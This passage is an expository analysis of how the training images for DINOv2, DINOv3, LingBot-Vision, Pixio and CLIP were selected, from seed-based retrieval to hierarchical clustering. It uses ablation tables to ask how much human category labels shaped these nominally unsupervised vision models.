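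Meta AI's announcement, *DINOv2* (2023), gives two reasons for selecting pictures: to discard irrelevant ones and to balance the collection across concepts. Doing this by hand for a billion pictures would have been impractical, so a program did it. The program needed examples of what to look for, which people had chosen for earlier research, mostly by category.

### From a web crawl to 142 million pictures

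The pool came from a public archive of crawled web pages. Oquab and colleagues collected the images on each page, left out unsafe and restricted sites, filtered out sexual content and blurred identifiable faces. About 1.2 billion images remained.

They then removed near-copies. A copy-detection network gave each picture a vector, and the program linked close neighbours whose similarity exceeded 0.6, keeping one picture from each linked group. With a stricter threshold of 0.45, it also discarded every picture that closely resembled one in the datasets they planned to use for testing, so the later search could not bring back copies of test pictures. This left 744 million pictures.

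To select the images, a different network turned each seed picture and each web picture into a feature vector. The program scaled the vectors to length one and compared them by their dot product, as MoCo does. The network was a large vision transformer trained by self-supervision on ImageNet-22k, the full ImageNet. It was trained without the labels, but it learned which pictures are alike from a collection that people had assembled noun by noun.

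For seed datasets with more than a million pictures, the program took a fixed number of nearest neighbours for each seed, typically four. Matches well beyond the fourth still looked good, but taking more meant that more seeds shared the same neighbours. For the 1,000-class ImageNet, however, Oquab and colleagues took 32 neighbours per picture because they wanted the retrieved pictures to form a core part of the collection.

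Smaller datasets would have contributed very little this way, so for them the program divided the web pictures into 100,000 clusters with k-means. It then took 10,000 web pictures from each cluster that matched more than three of a dataset's pictures, up to a million per dataset. For example, the 1,020 training pictures in Flowers-102 matched 106 clusters. That gave 1.06 million web pictures, which the program cut to a million, or nearly a thousand for each training picture.

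### The seed datasets

The table groups the seed datasets by the kind of label they have. The last column gives the number of pictures, in millions, that each group added to LVD-142M, including any seeds that went in directly.

| Seed datasets | Built with category labels? | Also used as tests? | Pictures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-22k | Yes | No | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Yes | Yes | 41.0 |
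| Caltech 101, CUB-200-2011 (birds), DTD (textures), FGVC-Aircraft, Flowers-102, Food-101, Oxford-IIIT Pet, Stanford Cars, SUN397 (scenes), Pascal VOC 2007 | Yes | Yes | 10.0 |
| ADE20K, Cityscapes, Pascal VOC 2012 | Yes, for each pixel | Yes | 3.0 |
| Google Landmarks v2 | No, but with names of individual landmarks | No | 7.9 |
| Met (artworks), Oxford, Paris, AmsterTime | No, but with matches between pictures of the same work or place | Yes | 4.8 |
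| KITTI, NYU Depth V2, SUN RGB-D | Used here for measured distances, though all three also have object labels | Yes | 3.0 |
| Mapillary SLS (street views) | No, but with locations | No | 1.4 |

ImageNet's own pictures and those retrieved for their likeness to them make up 79 per cent of LVD-142M, while a small dataset such as ADE20K accounts for less than 1 per cent. About 88 per cent of the collection came from the web search. The rest is ImageNet-22k, Google Landmarks and Mapillary, which the researchers included directly.

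Of these 24 datasets, 21 were also used as tests. A second list in the paper shows two more used for both purposes, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although they do not appear in the breakdown of the 142 million pictures. Oquab and colleagues say openly that they included as many datasets as possible to cover many domains, and kept a few aside to measure performance elsewhere.

Most seeds came from the training part of a dataset, and the program had removed near-copies of the test pictures from the pool, so the overlap is not cheating in the usual sense. For Oxford, Paris and AmsterTime, however, the seeds appear to be the same pictures that the tests search. In all 21 cases, the selection favoured web pictures that resembled the material in a later test.

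### What one terrier brings in

The 1,000-class ImageNet includes photographs of the Bedlington terrier, a pale, curly-coated dog, because ImageNet's makers searched for the breed by name and the competition's organisers then gave it a class of its own.

DINOv2's program computes the photograph's features, ranks the 744 million web pictures by similarity and keeps the top 32, without using the word "Bedlington". Many of these are probably pale, curly dogs, and they are likely to be framed like the original, since the features describe the whole picture. An average class has about 1,281 training pictures, so the program looks for about 41,000 web pictures per class. The web pool may not contain that many Bedlington terriers, in which case some of the retrieved pictures will show poodles or lambs.

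Now suppose the organisers had given all dogs a single class of the usual size. Dog photographs would then have made about 41,000 requests. With a separate class for each breed, they made several million. Nothing changed on the web, and the program ignores labels in both cases. The decision to divide dogs by breed alone multiplied the requests by the number of breeds. (ImageNet-22k's pictures would bring in more dogs in either case.)

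The embedding network may have strengthened the effect. It was trained on a collection with many dogs, and Tian and colleagues had found that networks trained only on dog pictures got better at telling breeds apart. A network trained on few dog pictures might have ranked the terrier's neighbours by how similar their lawns or lighting were.

So the selection passes on category information without labels. Although DINOv2 doesn't learn that the 41,000 pictures belong together, it trains on far more pictures of similar dogs than a random sample of the web would provide, and the training rewards it for telling those pictures apart.

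### The comparison with random web pictures

To test whether the selection helped, Oquab and colleagues trained the same 1.1-billion-parameter network on four collections, for the same number of updates. The collections were ImageNet-22k, ImageNet-22k without the 1,000 classes used in the standard test, LVD-142M, and a random sample of 142 million pictures from the web source used for LVD-142M. These runs were shorter than the one that produced the released model.

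The scores on ImageNet and the more difficult ImageNet-A come from linear probes. ADE20K tests how well a model labels every pixel in a scene, and Oxford tests how well it finds other pictures of the same building. iNaturalist tests how well it names species, and Places205 how well it names scenes. Higher scores are better on all of these benchmarks.

| Test | ImageNet-22k | ImageNet-22k without the 1,000 classes | Random web pictures | LVD-142M | *LVD-142M minus random* |
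|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 85.9 | 85.3 | 83.3 | 85.8 | *+2.5* |
| ImageNet-A | 73.5 | 70.3 | 59.4 | 73.9 | *+14.5* |
| ADE20K | 46.6 | 46.2 | 48.5 | 47.7 | *−0.8* |
| Oxford | 62.5 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 64.6 | *+10.3* |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 81.1 | 80.1 | 68.0 | 82.3 | *+14.3* |
| iNaturalist 2021 | 85.6 | 85.1 | 76.4 | 86.4 | *+10.0* |
| Places205 | 67.0 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 | *+0.4* |

Selection helped greatly with difficult objects, species and buildings. It helped a little on the standard ImageNet test, made almost no difference to scene recognition, and may have slightly harmed pixel labelling. Only one network was trained on each collection, so differences of less than a point are weak evidence either way. But the network trained on ImageNet-22k, the most thoroughly hand-checked of the four collections, scored 1.9 points lower on ADE20K than the one trained on random pictures.

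In this table, curation works better on most benchmarks, as Oquab and colleagues conclude. A different choice of benchmarks could have made the advantage look much smaller, because four of the seven depend on recognising particular objects or species. ImageNet is well suited to those because it divides animals into fine categories.

The DINOv2 paper also reports that LVD-142M did better on iNaturalist and Places205, neither of which had supplied seeds, and takes this as proof that scale and diversity help in unseen domains. But these domains were hardly unseen, since the seeds included birds, flowers, ImageNet's many animals and the scenes in SUN397. The random pictures also did nearly as well as LVD-142M on Places205.

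Training on random pictures also worked better than earlier work might suggest. SEER's 10-billion-parameter network, trained on Instagram pictures, scored 79.8 per cent on the ImageNet probe. DINOv2's method reached 83.3 per cent on random web pictures with about a ninth as many parameters, and selecting pictures by likeness raised this to 85.8. More than half of the six-point improvement over SEER therefore came without that selection.

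The released DINOv2 also recognised household objects from low-income homes more accurately than SEER, at 67.4 per cent compared with 59.7. The two networks differ in nearly everything, so this is weak evidence about the effect of the training pictures, but it does show that a network trained on a curated collection can do better than SEER on this task.

### Why the random pictures did worse

The four collections differ in several ways. One explanation for the results is that a network does well on a test when its training pictures resemble those in the test. A later experiment in *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025) supports this. The paper introduced CAPI, a method that hides patches of a picture and predicts which learned group each one belongs to. The researchers trained the same network on different collections, including Places205, which mostly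 contains pictures of scenes, then tested it by training a small classifier on its frozen features.

| Training pictures | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | iNaturalist 2021 | Places205 | SUN397 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 82.9 | 47.5 | 43.7 | 76.8 | 65.4 | 70.9 |
| ImageNet-22k | 83.6 | 55.2 | 52.4 | 82.0 | 66.3 | 74.5 |
| Places205 | 79.2 | 39.1 | 33.0 | 73.4 | 68.6 | 77.5 |
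| LVD-142M | 83.8 | 55.3 | 56.8 | 81.2 | 67.1 | 75.6 |

Training on Places205 gave the best results on both scene tests and the worst on everything else. The contrast with ImageNet comes from what the pictures show. It can't come from curation, because people selected both datasets by category, or from pairs of crops that miss each other's contents, because CAPI doesn't match crops. The random web sample may likewise have done badly on species simply because it contained few photographs of wildlife.

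Balance could also explain part of the gap. Some subjects fill the web and others hardly appear, whereas the selection gives every seed in a large dataset the same number of requests and caps the contribution of each small one. DINOv2's training may benefit from this, because it borrows SwAV's step for filling groups evenly, and Assran and colleagues had shown that losses of this kind can suffer when batches contain few classes. DINOv2 also has a loss term called KoLeo, which pushes the features of different pictures apart:

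$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KoLeo}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance from picture $i$ to its nearest neighbour in a batch of $n$. The penalty is large when two pictures have almost the same features. Adding this term raised the Oxford score from 55.6 to 63.9, nearly as much as selecting the pictures did, so how the loss spreads features can matter about as much as the data on a test like this one. Testing the effect of balance alone would require evening out the web sample without seeds, which DINOv3's developers later did by clustering.

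Image quality is harder to assess. A web crawl is likely to pick up logos, banners and product pictures as well as photographs. Searching with photographs as examples would remove many of the other images, whatever categories the examples belonged to. Oquab and colleagues could have tested this by using ordinary holiday photos as examples, but their ablation doesn't include that condition.

The remaining candidate is category information. The seeds cover thousands of nouns and divide some categories very finely. In the ablation, leaving out the 1,000 classes lowered accuracy on them by only 0.6 points, so a network evidently doesn't need a collection arranged around the test's categories to separate them. However, about 21,000 other nouns remained, some closely related to the missing ones. The Oxford score fell the most, by 3.8 points, although the missing classes were not chosen for their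 buildings. The differences between the two runs may therefore also reflect chance or the loss of pictures.

The ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the web search either, because LVD-142M contains all of ImageNet-22k, which did nearly as well on its own on most tests. The other 128 million pictures added at most 2.1 points, on Oxford, and CAPI did slightly better on species recognition without them. However, Oquab and colleagues found that LVD-142M's advantage grew with the size of the network. Training on the retrieved pictures alone would have shown whether pictures similar to ImageNet's can replace them.

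### The case for "without supervision"

The full title of the DINOv2 paper ends with "without Supervision". This description is defensible because no label or caption enters the training loss, and images are selected only by comparison with other images. Oquab and colleagues contrast this selection method with earlier projects that filtered web images using hashtags or other text.

They also have a reason to avoid text. Meta AI gives the example of a chair in a large purple room with the caption "single oak chair". Training on that caption does little to make a network represent the room or the chair's place in it. For some pictures, such as those of cells under a microscope, there are too few experts to write labels at the scale training needs.

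These are good arguments for leaving labels and captions out of the loss. They don't show that the training pictures are free of human categories, and the paper doesn't quite claim that. The abstract calls the data "curated", and the appendix lists every seed dataset and its role in testing, which provides much of the disclosure that Lao later asked for. The paper uses "supervision" in the narrow sense that He and colleagues had used for MoCo.

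Oquab and colleagues go too far when they write that they "use no pretrained encoders, metadata nor supervision to filter images", because the network that measured similarity was a pretrained encoder. They may have meant an encoder trained with text, such as CLIP, since the works they compare themselves with had used one. Meta AI similarly writes that DINOv2 can learn from any collection of images. This is true, but in the ablation, scores on some tests dropped by 14 points when the collection was random.

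Later descriptions of DINOv2 tend to repeat the claim that it learned without labels but leave out how its training images were chosen. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* credits DINOv2 with learning general features "from images alone, without labels nor captions". It mentions in the same sentence that this took a large curated dataset, but a reader could easily miss that the curation began with labelled collections.

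### LingBot-Vision's 161 million pictures

The method was still in use in 2026. In *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe LingBot-Vision, a network of about 1.1 billion parameters from the company Robbyant. They started with about 2 billion web pictures and 24 seed datasets, including both versions of ImageNet, Google Landmarks and Mapillary. They retrieved about 143 million pictures, and seed pictures included directly brought the total to 160.75 million. They give the retrieved share as about five-sixths, but by their counts it is 89 per cent.

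This time a small DINOv2 network measured the similarity. Oquab and colleagues had trained their small networks to imitate the largest one, which had learned from LVD-142M. A network trained on ImageNet-22k had helped select the images in LVD-142M. ImageNet's nouns therefore influenced the new collection through the seeds and, indirectly, through the similarity measure. Fu and colleagues write that LingBot-Vision learns from raw images without human annotations or pretrained backbones. That describes how the main network was trained, but not how its images were chosen.

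LingBot-Vision's developers attribute their results to the training signal. Their program finds likely edges in each picture, hides the patches that contain them, and trains the network to reconstruct the edges as well as the usual features. With a linear layer on frozen features, the network estimated distances in NYU Depth V2's indoor pictures with an error of 0.296, compared with 0.372 for DINOv2 and 0.309 for the much larger DINOv3. On the ImageNet probe it scored 86.3 per cent, slightly below DINOv2's 87.0.

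NYU Depth V2, ADE20K, Cityscapes and Pascal VOC, on which Fu and colleagues tested the network, were also seed datasets. DINOv2 had used the same four as seeds, so they don't obviously favour the newer network, but the two networks drew on different web pools. Fu and colleagues avoided this difference in a smaller experiment by training networks on the 1,000-class ImageNet alone, with and without the edge task. Adding the task raised the share of accurate distance estimates from 81.4 to 84.7 per cent, and k-NN accuracy on ImageNet from 81.6 to 82.0. With the images held fixed, changing the training signal improved distance estimation much more than object classification.

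## DINOv3 and three ways of choosing images

DINOv2's search could find only web pictures that resembled something in a seed dataset, so it could easily miss subjects that no earlier researcher had collected. In *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024) proposed choosing pictures without examples, by sorting the whole pool into groups of similar pictures and drawing evenly from the groups. DINOv3, Meta's 2025 successor to DINOv2, combined this method with the older search and added three public datasets directly.

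### Drawing evenly from an uneven pool

Vo and colleagues want a collection to be large, diverse and balanced, with roughly the same number of pictures for each concept. Suppose a pool contains 900 selfies, 90 pictures of dogs and 10 of orchids, and a researcher wants 30 pictures. A random draw contains on average 27 selfies, 2.7 dogs and 0.3 orchids, and nearly three draws in four have no orchid. A balanced draw takes 10 of each, so it includes every orchid and lowers each selfie's chance of being chosen from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

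With labels this would be easy. Without them, the obvious substitute is to run k-means on the pictures' features and take the same number from each cluster. The k-means procedure looks for the centres $c_j$ that minimise the total squared distance to the pictures' feature vectors $x_i$:

$$\sum_{j}\;\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{cluster } j} \lVert x_i - c_j \rVert^2$$

Unfortunately, this favours splitting common subjects into several clusters. Vo and colleagues imagine 5,000 points spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1 on a line, with two more points at 2 and two at 3. Most people would put three centres at 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 16.7. Splitting the 5,000 points between two centres and giving the other four a shared centre at 2.5 lowers the total to about 5.2 (the paper gives 6.0, which leads to the same conclusion). In the pool of 1,000 pictures, k-means might make eight clusters of selfies, one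 of dogs and one of orchids. Taking three pictures from each would then give 24 selfies, 3 dogs and 3 orchids. When Vo and colleagues divided a real web pool into 10,000 clusters, 300 of them showed websites.

Their solution is to cluster the clusters. The eight selfie centres are probably close together, so a second round of k-means can merge them. The full procedure has five steps:

1. A trained network turns every picture into a feature vector.
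2. The program runs k-means on the vectors to make a large number of small clusters.
3. It runs k-means on the centres of those clusters to make fewer, larger ones. To even these out, it keeps a few members near each centre, runs k-means on that smaller set, and assigns all the members to the new centres. It does this ten times.
4. It repeats step 3 at each higher level.
5. It divides the target number of pictures among the top clusters, divides each cluster's share among the clusters inside it, and so on down to the lowest level, where it draws pictures at random.

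In step 5, the program looks for the quota $n$ that minimises $|N - \sum_j \min(n, s_j)|$, where $N$ is the target and $s_j$ is the size of cluster $j$. For 30 pictures from the example pool, $n$ is 10. For 60, $n$ is 25, which gives 25 selfies, 25 dogs and only the 10 orchids in the pool, because the program never takes a picture twice.

In theory, repeated rounds of k-means spread the centres more evenly. If the data have density $p$ in $d$ dimensions, the density of the centres is roughly proportional to $p^{d/(d+2)}$, which is slightly flatter than $p$. After $T$ rounds the exponent is $(d/(d+2))^T$, which approaches zero, or a perfectly even spread, as $T$ grows. But this can be very slow. With 1,000 dimensions, the 31 rounds in the four-level version would lower the exponent only to 0.94, though they would lower it to 0.05 if pictures really vary in only about 20 independent ways. The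 theory therefore doesn't guarantee a balanced result in practice.

The experiments are more convincing. With a mid-sized network, accuracy on ImageNet-A was 46.9 per cent after training on the raw pool, 58.0 after selection with one level of clustering and 66.4 with four. But the gain depends heavily on where k-means starts. The program normally starts it from centres that are spread far apart. When Vo and colleagues started it from random pictures instead, most of which presumably showed common subjects, accuracy was only 47.7 per cent.

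### Raw, automatic and manual collections

For their main comparison, Vo and colleagues used a pool of 743 million web pictures, filtered much like DINOv2's. They grouped these into 10 million clusters at the lowest level and 10,000 at the top, then selected about 100 million pictures. They trained networks of DINOv2's largest size on several collections, including one of 100 million pictures retrieved for their similarity to the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. The Paris benchmark, like Oxford, tests how well a network finds other pictures of the same building.

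| Test | Full ImageNet, chosen by people | Retrieved with ImageNet pictures | Raw pool | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, k-NN | 83.0 | 83.4 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet, linear | 85.9 | 86.1 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 74.0 | 75.3 | 65.8 | 75.4 |
| ObjectNet | 62.9 | 65.1 | 67.1 | 69.3 |
| iNaturalist 2021 | 86.0 | 82.4 | 79.6 | 85.5 |
| Paris | 68.6 | 65.7 | 75.6 | 79.5 |
| ADE20K | 48.1 | 46.8 | 50.0 | 48.9 |

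Clustering improved on the raw pool by 0.7 to 9.6 points in every row except the last. It nearly matched the full ImageNet on ImageNet's own categories and on species, and clearly beat it on ObjectNet and Paris. Retrieval helped most with ImageNet's categories and did worse than the raw pool on ObjectNet and Paris. This pattern supports the view that searching by example underrepresents whatever the examples leave out.

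The raw pool beat the clustered collection on all six tests of pixel labelling and distance estimation, but by small margins. Vo and colleagues found a likely reason. Nine of the 50 largest clusters showed bedrooms, other indoor scenes or buildings. These pictures made up 5 per cent of the pool, about 35 million, but the selection kept only about 600,000 of them, or 0.6 per cent of the new collection. The program cut them because there were so many, and several of the tests use pictures of rooms. Giving each cluster equal weight is therefore a human judgement about what a network should be trained on, even though nobody names the clusters.

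Vo and colleagues also tested the effect of balance alone by resampling ImageNet so that class sizes followed a power law. Probe accuracy fell from 82.7 per cent with equal classes to 74.2 with an exponent of 1 and 57.0 with an exponent of 2. These effects are much larger than those Van Gansbeke and colleagues found with a mildly unbalanced subset. But with an exponent of 2, the largest of 1,000 classes supplies about 61 per cent of the collection, and an ImageNet class has only about 1,300 pictures. The resampled collection must therefore repeat pictures or be much smaller, so part of the fall probably comes from losing variety.

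### What went into DINOv3

For *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, which had already passed the platform's moderation. Their training collection has three parts.

The largest part of DINOv3's training data consists of 1,689 million pictures, about a tenth of the pool, chosen by hierarchical clustering. The clustering used features from a DINOv2 network and had five levels, from 200 million clusters at the bottom to 25,000 at the top. The second part consists of 28.5 million pictures found by a search like DINOv2's, with seed datasets chosen to cover concepts "relevant for downstream tasks". The third part consists of ImageNet-1k (the 1,000-class version), ImageNet-22k and Mapillary's street views, all included directly.

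ImageNet plays a larger role in training than its share of the dataset suggests, because the training program doesn't sample the parts in proportion to their size. One batch in ten comes entirely from ImageNet-1k. The first phase of training uses a million batches of 4,096 pictures, so about 410 million draws come from ImageNet-1k's 1.28 million pictures, or some 320 for each. The other 3.7 billion draws cover at least 1.7 billion pictures, an average of about two each. Siméoni and colleagues explain that earlier work had found a benefit in batches drawn from one small, very high-quality dataset, and say they included the public datasets to optimise performance.

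### How much clustering adds without seeds

Siméoni and colleagues compared the methods by training a network with about 7 billion parameters on each of four image collections. Each training run was a fifth as long as the first phase of the main run.

| Test | Raw | Clustering | Retrieval | Full mixture | *Clustering minus raw* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, k-NN | 80.1 | 79.4 | 84.0 | 84.6 | *−0.7* |
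| ImageNet, linear | 84.8 | 85.4 | 86.7 | 87.2 | *+0.6* |
| ObjectNet | 70.3 | 72.3 | 70.7 | 72.8 | *+2.0* |
| iNaturalist 2021 | 70.1 | 81.3 | 86.0 | 87.0 | *+11.2* |
| Paris | 63.3 | 85.2 | 82.7 | 85.9 | *+21.9* |

Clustering alone achieved 97 per cent of the full mixture's improvement over raw pictures on Paris, 80 per cent on ObjectNet, 66 per cent on iNaturalist and 25 per cent on the ImageNet probe. It didn't help at all on the k-NN test. Adding the seeds and public datasets to the clustered pictures raised the k-NN score by 5.2 points, which is not surprising given that a tenth of the batches come from ImageNet.

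The raw and clustered pictures both came from Instagram, so a difference in source can't explain these gains. The size of the collections probably mattered little. The retrieved collection had 139 million pictures and the others about 1.7 billion, but if these shorter runs used the usual batch size, each drew a picture only about 820 million times, so most of the pictures in the larger collections would never have been used. As in DINOv2's comparison, differences of less than a point could easily be chance.

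The released DINOv3 also improved for reasons that have nothing to do with its pictures. Long training had made the features of individual patches less accurate, so Siméoni and colleagues added a loss called Gram anchoring:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \rVert_F^2$$

Each row of $X_S$ is the current network's feature vector for one patch of an image, scaled to length one, and $X_G$ holds the vectors from an earlier copy of the network. The products contain the similarity of every patch to every other, so the loss keeps those similarities close to their earlier values but lets the features themselves change. The loss raised the score for labelling pixels in ADE20K from 50.3 to 55.7. DINOv2 scored 49.5 in the same paper, so most of the improvement over DINOv2 on this test came from the loss.

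Fu and colleagues point out that LingBot-Vision, whose pictures they chose without clustering, matches or beats networks trained on DINOv3's collection at tasks such as estimating distance. But clustering had shown no benefit over raw pictures on such tasks, so we can't tell from this result whether clustering helps with recognizing species or landmarks.

### The network behind the clusters

Clustering needs no seeds, but it relies on a network's features to determine which pictures are alike. If those features put terriers and hounds far apart, the example pool might have four top clusters instead of three, and dogs would get about 15 of the 30 places. If orchids and mosses had similar features, they might share a single place. The collection is balanced only across the groups that this network's features separate.

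DINOv3's clusters were based on DINOv2's features, so they depended indirectly on DINOv2's seeds, which included ImageNet and the Paris photographs. The clustering behind the 21.9-point gain on Paris used no seeds itself, but the network that supplied the features had already trained on web pictures resembling that test. The two-point gain on ObjectNet is better evidence for clustering because ObjectNet was not a seed, although its objects overlap with ImageNet's categories.

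Vo and colleagues tested how much the choice of feature network matters. They applied the same procedure to their web pool with features from three networks, then trained a mid-sized network on each resulting collection.

| Source of the features used for clustering | ImageNet, k-NN | ImageNet-A | iNaturalist 2021 | Oxford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 73.6 | 46.9 | 73.8 | 14.3 |
| Network trained on the raw pool | 71.5 | 39.6 | 72.0 | 28.4 |
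| Network trained on ImageNet-1k | 79.6 | 66.4 | 82.3 | 32.1 |
| Network trained on ImageNet-22k | 79.2 | 69.1 | 82.5 | 30.1 |

When the features came from the raw pool, clustering did worse than no selection on six of the seven tests in the full comparison, and improved results only on Oxford. So on ordinary web pictures, nearly all of the method's benefit depended on a network trained on a collection assembled by people. Vo and colleagues list this dependence among their limitations, and say they used ImageNet-1k instead of ImageNet-22k for their main results to limit the manual work involved. Siméoni and colleagues' choice of DINOv2 increased the reliance on manual work.

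This does not prove that ImageNet's categories helped, because a network trained on ImageNet may have better features of every kind. The final network also scored 66.4 on ImageNet-A, compared with 38.8 for the ImageNet-1k network that supplied the features, so the new pictures contributed more than a copy of ImageNet would have.

Raw features were good enough in one case. Vo and colleagues clustered 18 million satellite pictures using a network trained on the same pictures, then kept half. Estimates of tree height improved, with the average share of variation explained rising from 0.51 to 0.61. Most of the pool showed vegetation, so its contents were probably far less uneven than the web's. Human-selected features may be necessary only when a few subjects dominate the pool.

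Siméoni and colleagues took their pictures from Instagram and used DINOv2's features to determine what counted as a concept, so their claim that the clustered subset "guarantees a balanced coverage of all visual concepts appearing on the web" is too strong. Vo and colleagues more carefully describe a concept as something shared by data points that are "similar according to human perception". By that definition, features shaped by human choices are an advantage, but they make it harder to claim that the groups come from the pictures alone.

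*IronViT* (2026) describes the same balanced sampling with features from CLIP. The sampling program uses no text, but captions shaped CLIP's features, so people's words can affect which pictures count as similar and therefore how many of each kind the program keeps.

### Pixio's criticism

Yang, Li and colleagues argue in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) that DINOv2 and DINOv3 rely on "excessive benchmark-centric data curation". They object that both used benchmark pictures as search queries and also trained directly on some benchmarks' pictures, repeating them up to 100 times. They accept that this produces good scores in the short run, but worry that the networks may be fragile on pictures unlike those in the benchmarks.

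Siméoni and colleagues state the same aims and methods, so the facts behind this criticism are not in dispute. It is less clear whether these choices make the networks fragile. The full mixture scored highest on all five tests in the DINOv3 comparison, including ObjectNet. But those tests use familiar objects, species and buildings, so they are a poor check of how well the network works on new kinds of pictures.

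Yang and colleagues' alternative, Pixio, is an improved masked autoencoder. It has a deeper decoder, hides larger blocks and adds several vectors that summarise the whole picture. They trained it on 2 billion pictures from the web. Product photographs and pictures full of text dominated the raw collection, so they used two automatic rules to reduce their number.

The first rule favours pictures that are hard to reconstruct. A Pixio network trained on the raw collection computes a reconstruction loss $l_i$ for each picture, and the program accepts the picture if $l_i \geq u$, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A mug on a white background with a loss of 0.2 has a 20% chance of being accepted, while a crowded market with a loss of 0.8 has an 80% chance. Text is also hard to reconstruct, so this rule alone would favour documents. The second rule therefore removes pictures with little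 colour variety, such as black print on white paper.

Neither rule uses seeds, and the network that computes the loss was trained only on the raw collection. People still decided that catalogues and documents should make up less of the training data, but that decision carries very little information about which pictures belong together. Yang and colleagues had also tried selecting pictures with many edges, but stopped because this favoured repetitive textures such as grass and brick.

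This comparison of several image sources used Pixio's training method on a smaller scale. A lower distance error is better, while higher scores are better on the other measures.

| Training pictures | ImageNet, k-NN | Distance error, NYU Depth V2 | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 77.2 | 0.395 | 42.9 |
| Full ImageNet | 75.2 | 0.360 | 44.8 |
| 2 billion web pictures, unfiltered | 54.2 | 0.351 | 44.7 |
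| 2 billion web pictures, filtered | 59.5 | 0.321 | 46.8 |

The two rules improved every score, and the filtered pictures were better than ImageNet for estimating distance and labelling pixels. For classifying ImageNet's own categories, they were almost 16 points worse than the full ImageNet. DINOv3's method lost only 4.5 points on the same test when it used raw Instagram pictures instead of the full mixture. The comparison is rough because the networks differ greatly in size, and larger ones had previously done better with random pictures. Still, it suggests that pixel reconstruction depends more than DINOv3's method on selected pictures to separate people's categories.

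Yang and colleagues then compared a Pixio network of 631 million parameters with a DINOv3 network of 841 million, both smaller copies that had learned from a larger network. With the features frozen and a trainable head on top, Pixio's error on NYU Depth V2 was 0.268 and DINOv3's was 0.320. Pixio also averaged higher on a set of robot tasks, 78.4 to 75.3, and did better at reconstructing indoor scenes in 3D. On ADE20K the two were close, with Pixio ahead by 1.3 points with the larger head and behind by 0.1 with a linear one.

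Some of these margins depend heavily on the test's set-up. With a linear head, Yang and colleagues report errors on NYU Depth V2 of 0.366 for Pixio, 0.559 for DINOv3 and 0.560 for DINOv2's largest network. That same DINOv2 network had an error of 0.372 in Siméoni and colleagues' version of the test. Pixio's lead with a linear head may therefore reflect the set-up as much as the features.

When the researchers trained whole distance-estimating systems on synthetic pictures, Pixio did slightly worse than both DINO networks on street scenes from the driving dataset KITTI. The researchers attribute this to the more than one million Mapillary pictures in DINOv2's training data. That fits their criticism, but the street pictures can't be the whole explanation, because Pixio beat both networks on KITTI when the features were frozen and the head had trained on KITTI itself.

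Pixio is weakest at naming objects. Its largest version, with 5.4 billion parameters, scored 68.4 per cent on the ImageNet k-NN test. Yang and colleagues point out that Pixio does not deliberately train on ImageNet, whereas DINOv3 does so in a tenth of its batches. However, DINOv3's method reached 80.1 per cent when trained on random Instagram pictures, so much of Pixio's shortfall probably comes from its training task.

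These results show that a network can estimate distance very well without training on benchmark pictures, but they don't show that DINOv3's selection of pictures harmed it, because Pixio differs from DINOv3 in both its training task and its pictures. Training Pixio on DINOv3's mixture, or DINOv3 on Pixio's pictures, would separate the two effects.

Pixio's pictures may also involve more human selection than the phrase "minimal human curation" in its abstract suggests. Yang and colleagues write that they "follow MetaCLIP" to collect them. MetaCLIP, a method for building CLIP's training data, gathers pictures from web pages, keeps those whose captions match a list of terms, and limits how many it takes for each term. If Yang and colleagues used only the gathering step, their collection began close to the raw web. If they also applied the matching, a photograph whose caption contained none of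 the terms would never have reached Pixio's filters. They describe a raw pool full of product pictures, which fits either possibility, since product captions contain plenty of nouns that could match the list.

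## CLIP and captions as a training signal

The DINO networks train on pixels alone, even where people's categories helped to select the pictures. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, also trains on the text that accompanied each picture on the web. Nobody sorts those pictures into categories first, so researchers have not agreed on what to call this kind of learning. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) cite four earlier projects that learned from pictures paired with text, whose researchers variously called their methods unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. They call their training signal natural language supervision.

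A caption can contain category information, since the word "dog" links a picture with other pictures of dogs. But CLIP was also trained on different pictures from most image-only networks, and on far more of them, so its success alone doesn't show what the captions contributed.

### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP trains two networks together. One turns a picture into a vector, the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length, and the program scales both to length one. In a batch of $N$ pairs, let $u_i$ be the vector of picture $i$ and $v_j$ the vector of caption $j$. The program computes a score $S_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j / \tau$ for every picture with every caption, and training minimises

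$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{S_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{S_{ji}}}\right]$$

This is the InfoNCE loss applied in both directions. The first term is high when a picture scores well with other pictures' captions, and the second is high when a caption scores well with other captions' pictures. OpenAI's batches had 32,768 pairs, and training adjusted the temperature $\tau$ along with the networks' weights.

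The effect is visible in a batch of three pairs with the following similarities $u_i \cdot v_j$, where the correct pairs are on the diagonal.

| | "dog on a beach" | "dog in a garden" | "blue cup on a table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a Labrador | **0.6** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Photograph of a terrier | 0.4 | **0.6** | 0.1 |
| Photograph of a cup | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.6** |

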